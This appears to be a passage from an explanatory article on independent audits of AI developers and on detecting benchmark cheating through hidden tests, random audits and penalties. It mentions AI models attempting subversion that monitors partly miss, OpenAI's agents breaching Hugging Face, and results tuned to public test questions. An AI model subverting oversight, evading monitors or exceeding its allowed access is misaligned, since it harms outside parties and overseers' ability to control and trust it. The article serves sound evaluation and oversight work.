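Neither arrangement clearly gives evaluators a free choice of metric. Apollo will assess four agreed claims, including that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. It can choose methods and run its own tests, but the claim doesn't define an attempt or specify which runs to include in the denominator. If Apollo counted only behaviour that OpenAI's monitors had flagged, and the monitors caught 60% of attempts, 30 flagged attempts would imply about 50 in total. Apollo's access to the monitoring systems should help it estimate how many attempts the monitors miss.

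ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment evaluations to find what they miss, so it can at least challenge the company's metrics. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the scope would be narrower than in METR's own proposal for such assessments. SecureBio is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's own risk report. METR has more freedom at Anthropic, but its October assessment of the company's research speed still relied partly on Anthropic's version of a benchmark index.

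Small teams also have to choose what to leave out. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects reading internal documents to take most of the team's time. An earlier investigation at OpenAI supports his view. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

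### Why developers limit access

Some limits on what evaluators can see are easy to defend. Evaluators rarely need customers' private data, and legal advice is confidential in any company. Developers also worry that published details would help malicious users, or that rivals would learn how they train their models and how much computing power they use. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds model architecture partly because its evaluators may also work for other companies. If an evaluation requires such details, Anthropic generally tries to share them after internal approval.

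METR's team is supposed to reduce this risk by working separately, so that even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see its material. Apollo's terms also allow OpenAI to withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically infeasible.

A trade secret can also be evidence of risk. For example, the speed of Anthropic's research is commercially sensitive, but outsiders need to know it to judge whether the company has crossed its own threshold. Letting evaluators see the evidence and redacting only the published report is a reasonable compromise. The case for restricting which employees evaluators can talk to is weaker, because OpenAI could protect confidential information by redacting the report, and evaluators can't investigate a problem they never hear about.

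The companies also choose their evaluators. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even with full freedom to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. Having a public body assign the evaluators under that agreement would remove some of this pressure.

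### Hidden tests, random audits and penalties

No single method of enforcement catches everything:

| Method | What it detects best | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Breaches that a rival can see in code and logs | Competitors' time, and exposure of methods | Reviewers tolerate a trick they share |
| Common rerun | Lucky runs and unequal set-ups | Computing and staff time | It covers only what the tester can access |
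| Hidden test set | Training on public questions or tuning to them | New questions and secrecy | Questions leak, and few people can check them |
| Random audit | Invented or unrepeatable results | Repeating the work | It repeats any fault in the metric |
| Embedded evaluators | Discarded results and internal behaviour | Months of expert time, and a risk of leaks | The company controls access |
| Penalties | Nothing by themselves | Investigations and disputes | Detection is unlikely, or the rule is vague |

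A model that scores much higher on public test questions than on new, hidden ones of equal difficulty has probably learned the public ones. But with 500 questions in each set and a true accuracy of 70%, chance alone often produces a gap of several percentage points, and the gap must be nearly 6 points to be statistically significant. An evaluator who tests a closed model through its developer's interface also sends the hidden questions to the developer, so they don't stay secret.

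Random audits work well for checking companies that publish many results. If an auditor checks a random 5% of all results, a company with one false result has a 5% chance of being caught, while a company with 20 false results has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20). MLPerf's rules for its inference benchmarks provide for an audit of a randomly chosen submission in each round.

An auditor who repeats the company's procedure will miss a fault in that procedure. Rerunning the benchmark with the same compiler would have confirmed any of the 2,600 marked SPEC results. A hidden program would probably have exposed the optimisation, because Intel couldn't have known the program's code in advance. Similarly, the EPA caught Hyundai and Kia by running its own coastdown tests.

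The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on the chance of detection. If a false score is worth $10 million to a company and the chance of being caught is 5%, the penalty must be more than $200 million for the expected cost to exceed the gain. At a 50% chance, that threshold falls to $20 million. Better detection is therefore a good substitute for very large fines, which few benchmark organisers could impose. SPEC can require a new test or refuse to publish a result, and Arena can remove a model whose public version differs from the one it rated.

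Heavy penalties are also hard to justify under a purpose clause, because a company may not have known that its method broke the rule. For a first violation, correcting or marking the result seems fairer, with a stronger penalty if the company continues after a ruling. Penalties should be higher for hiding a choice than for disclosing one that reviewers later reject. Otherwise, a company that publishes its settings takes a risk that a more secretive rival avoids.
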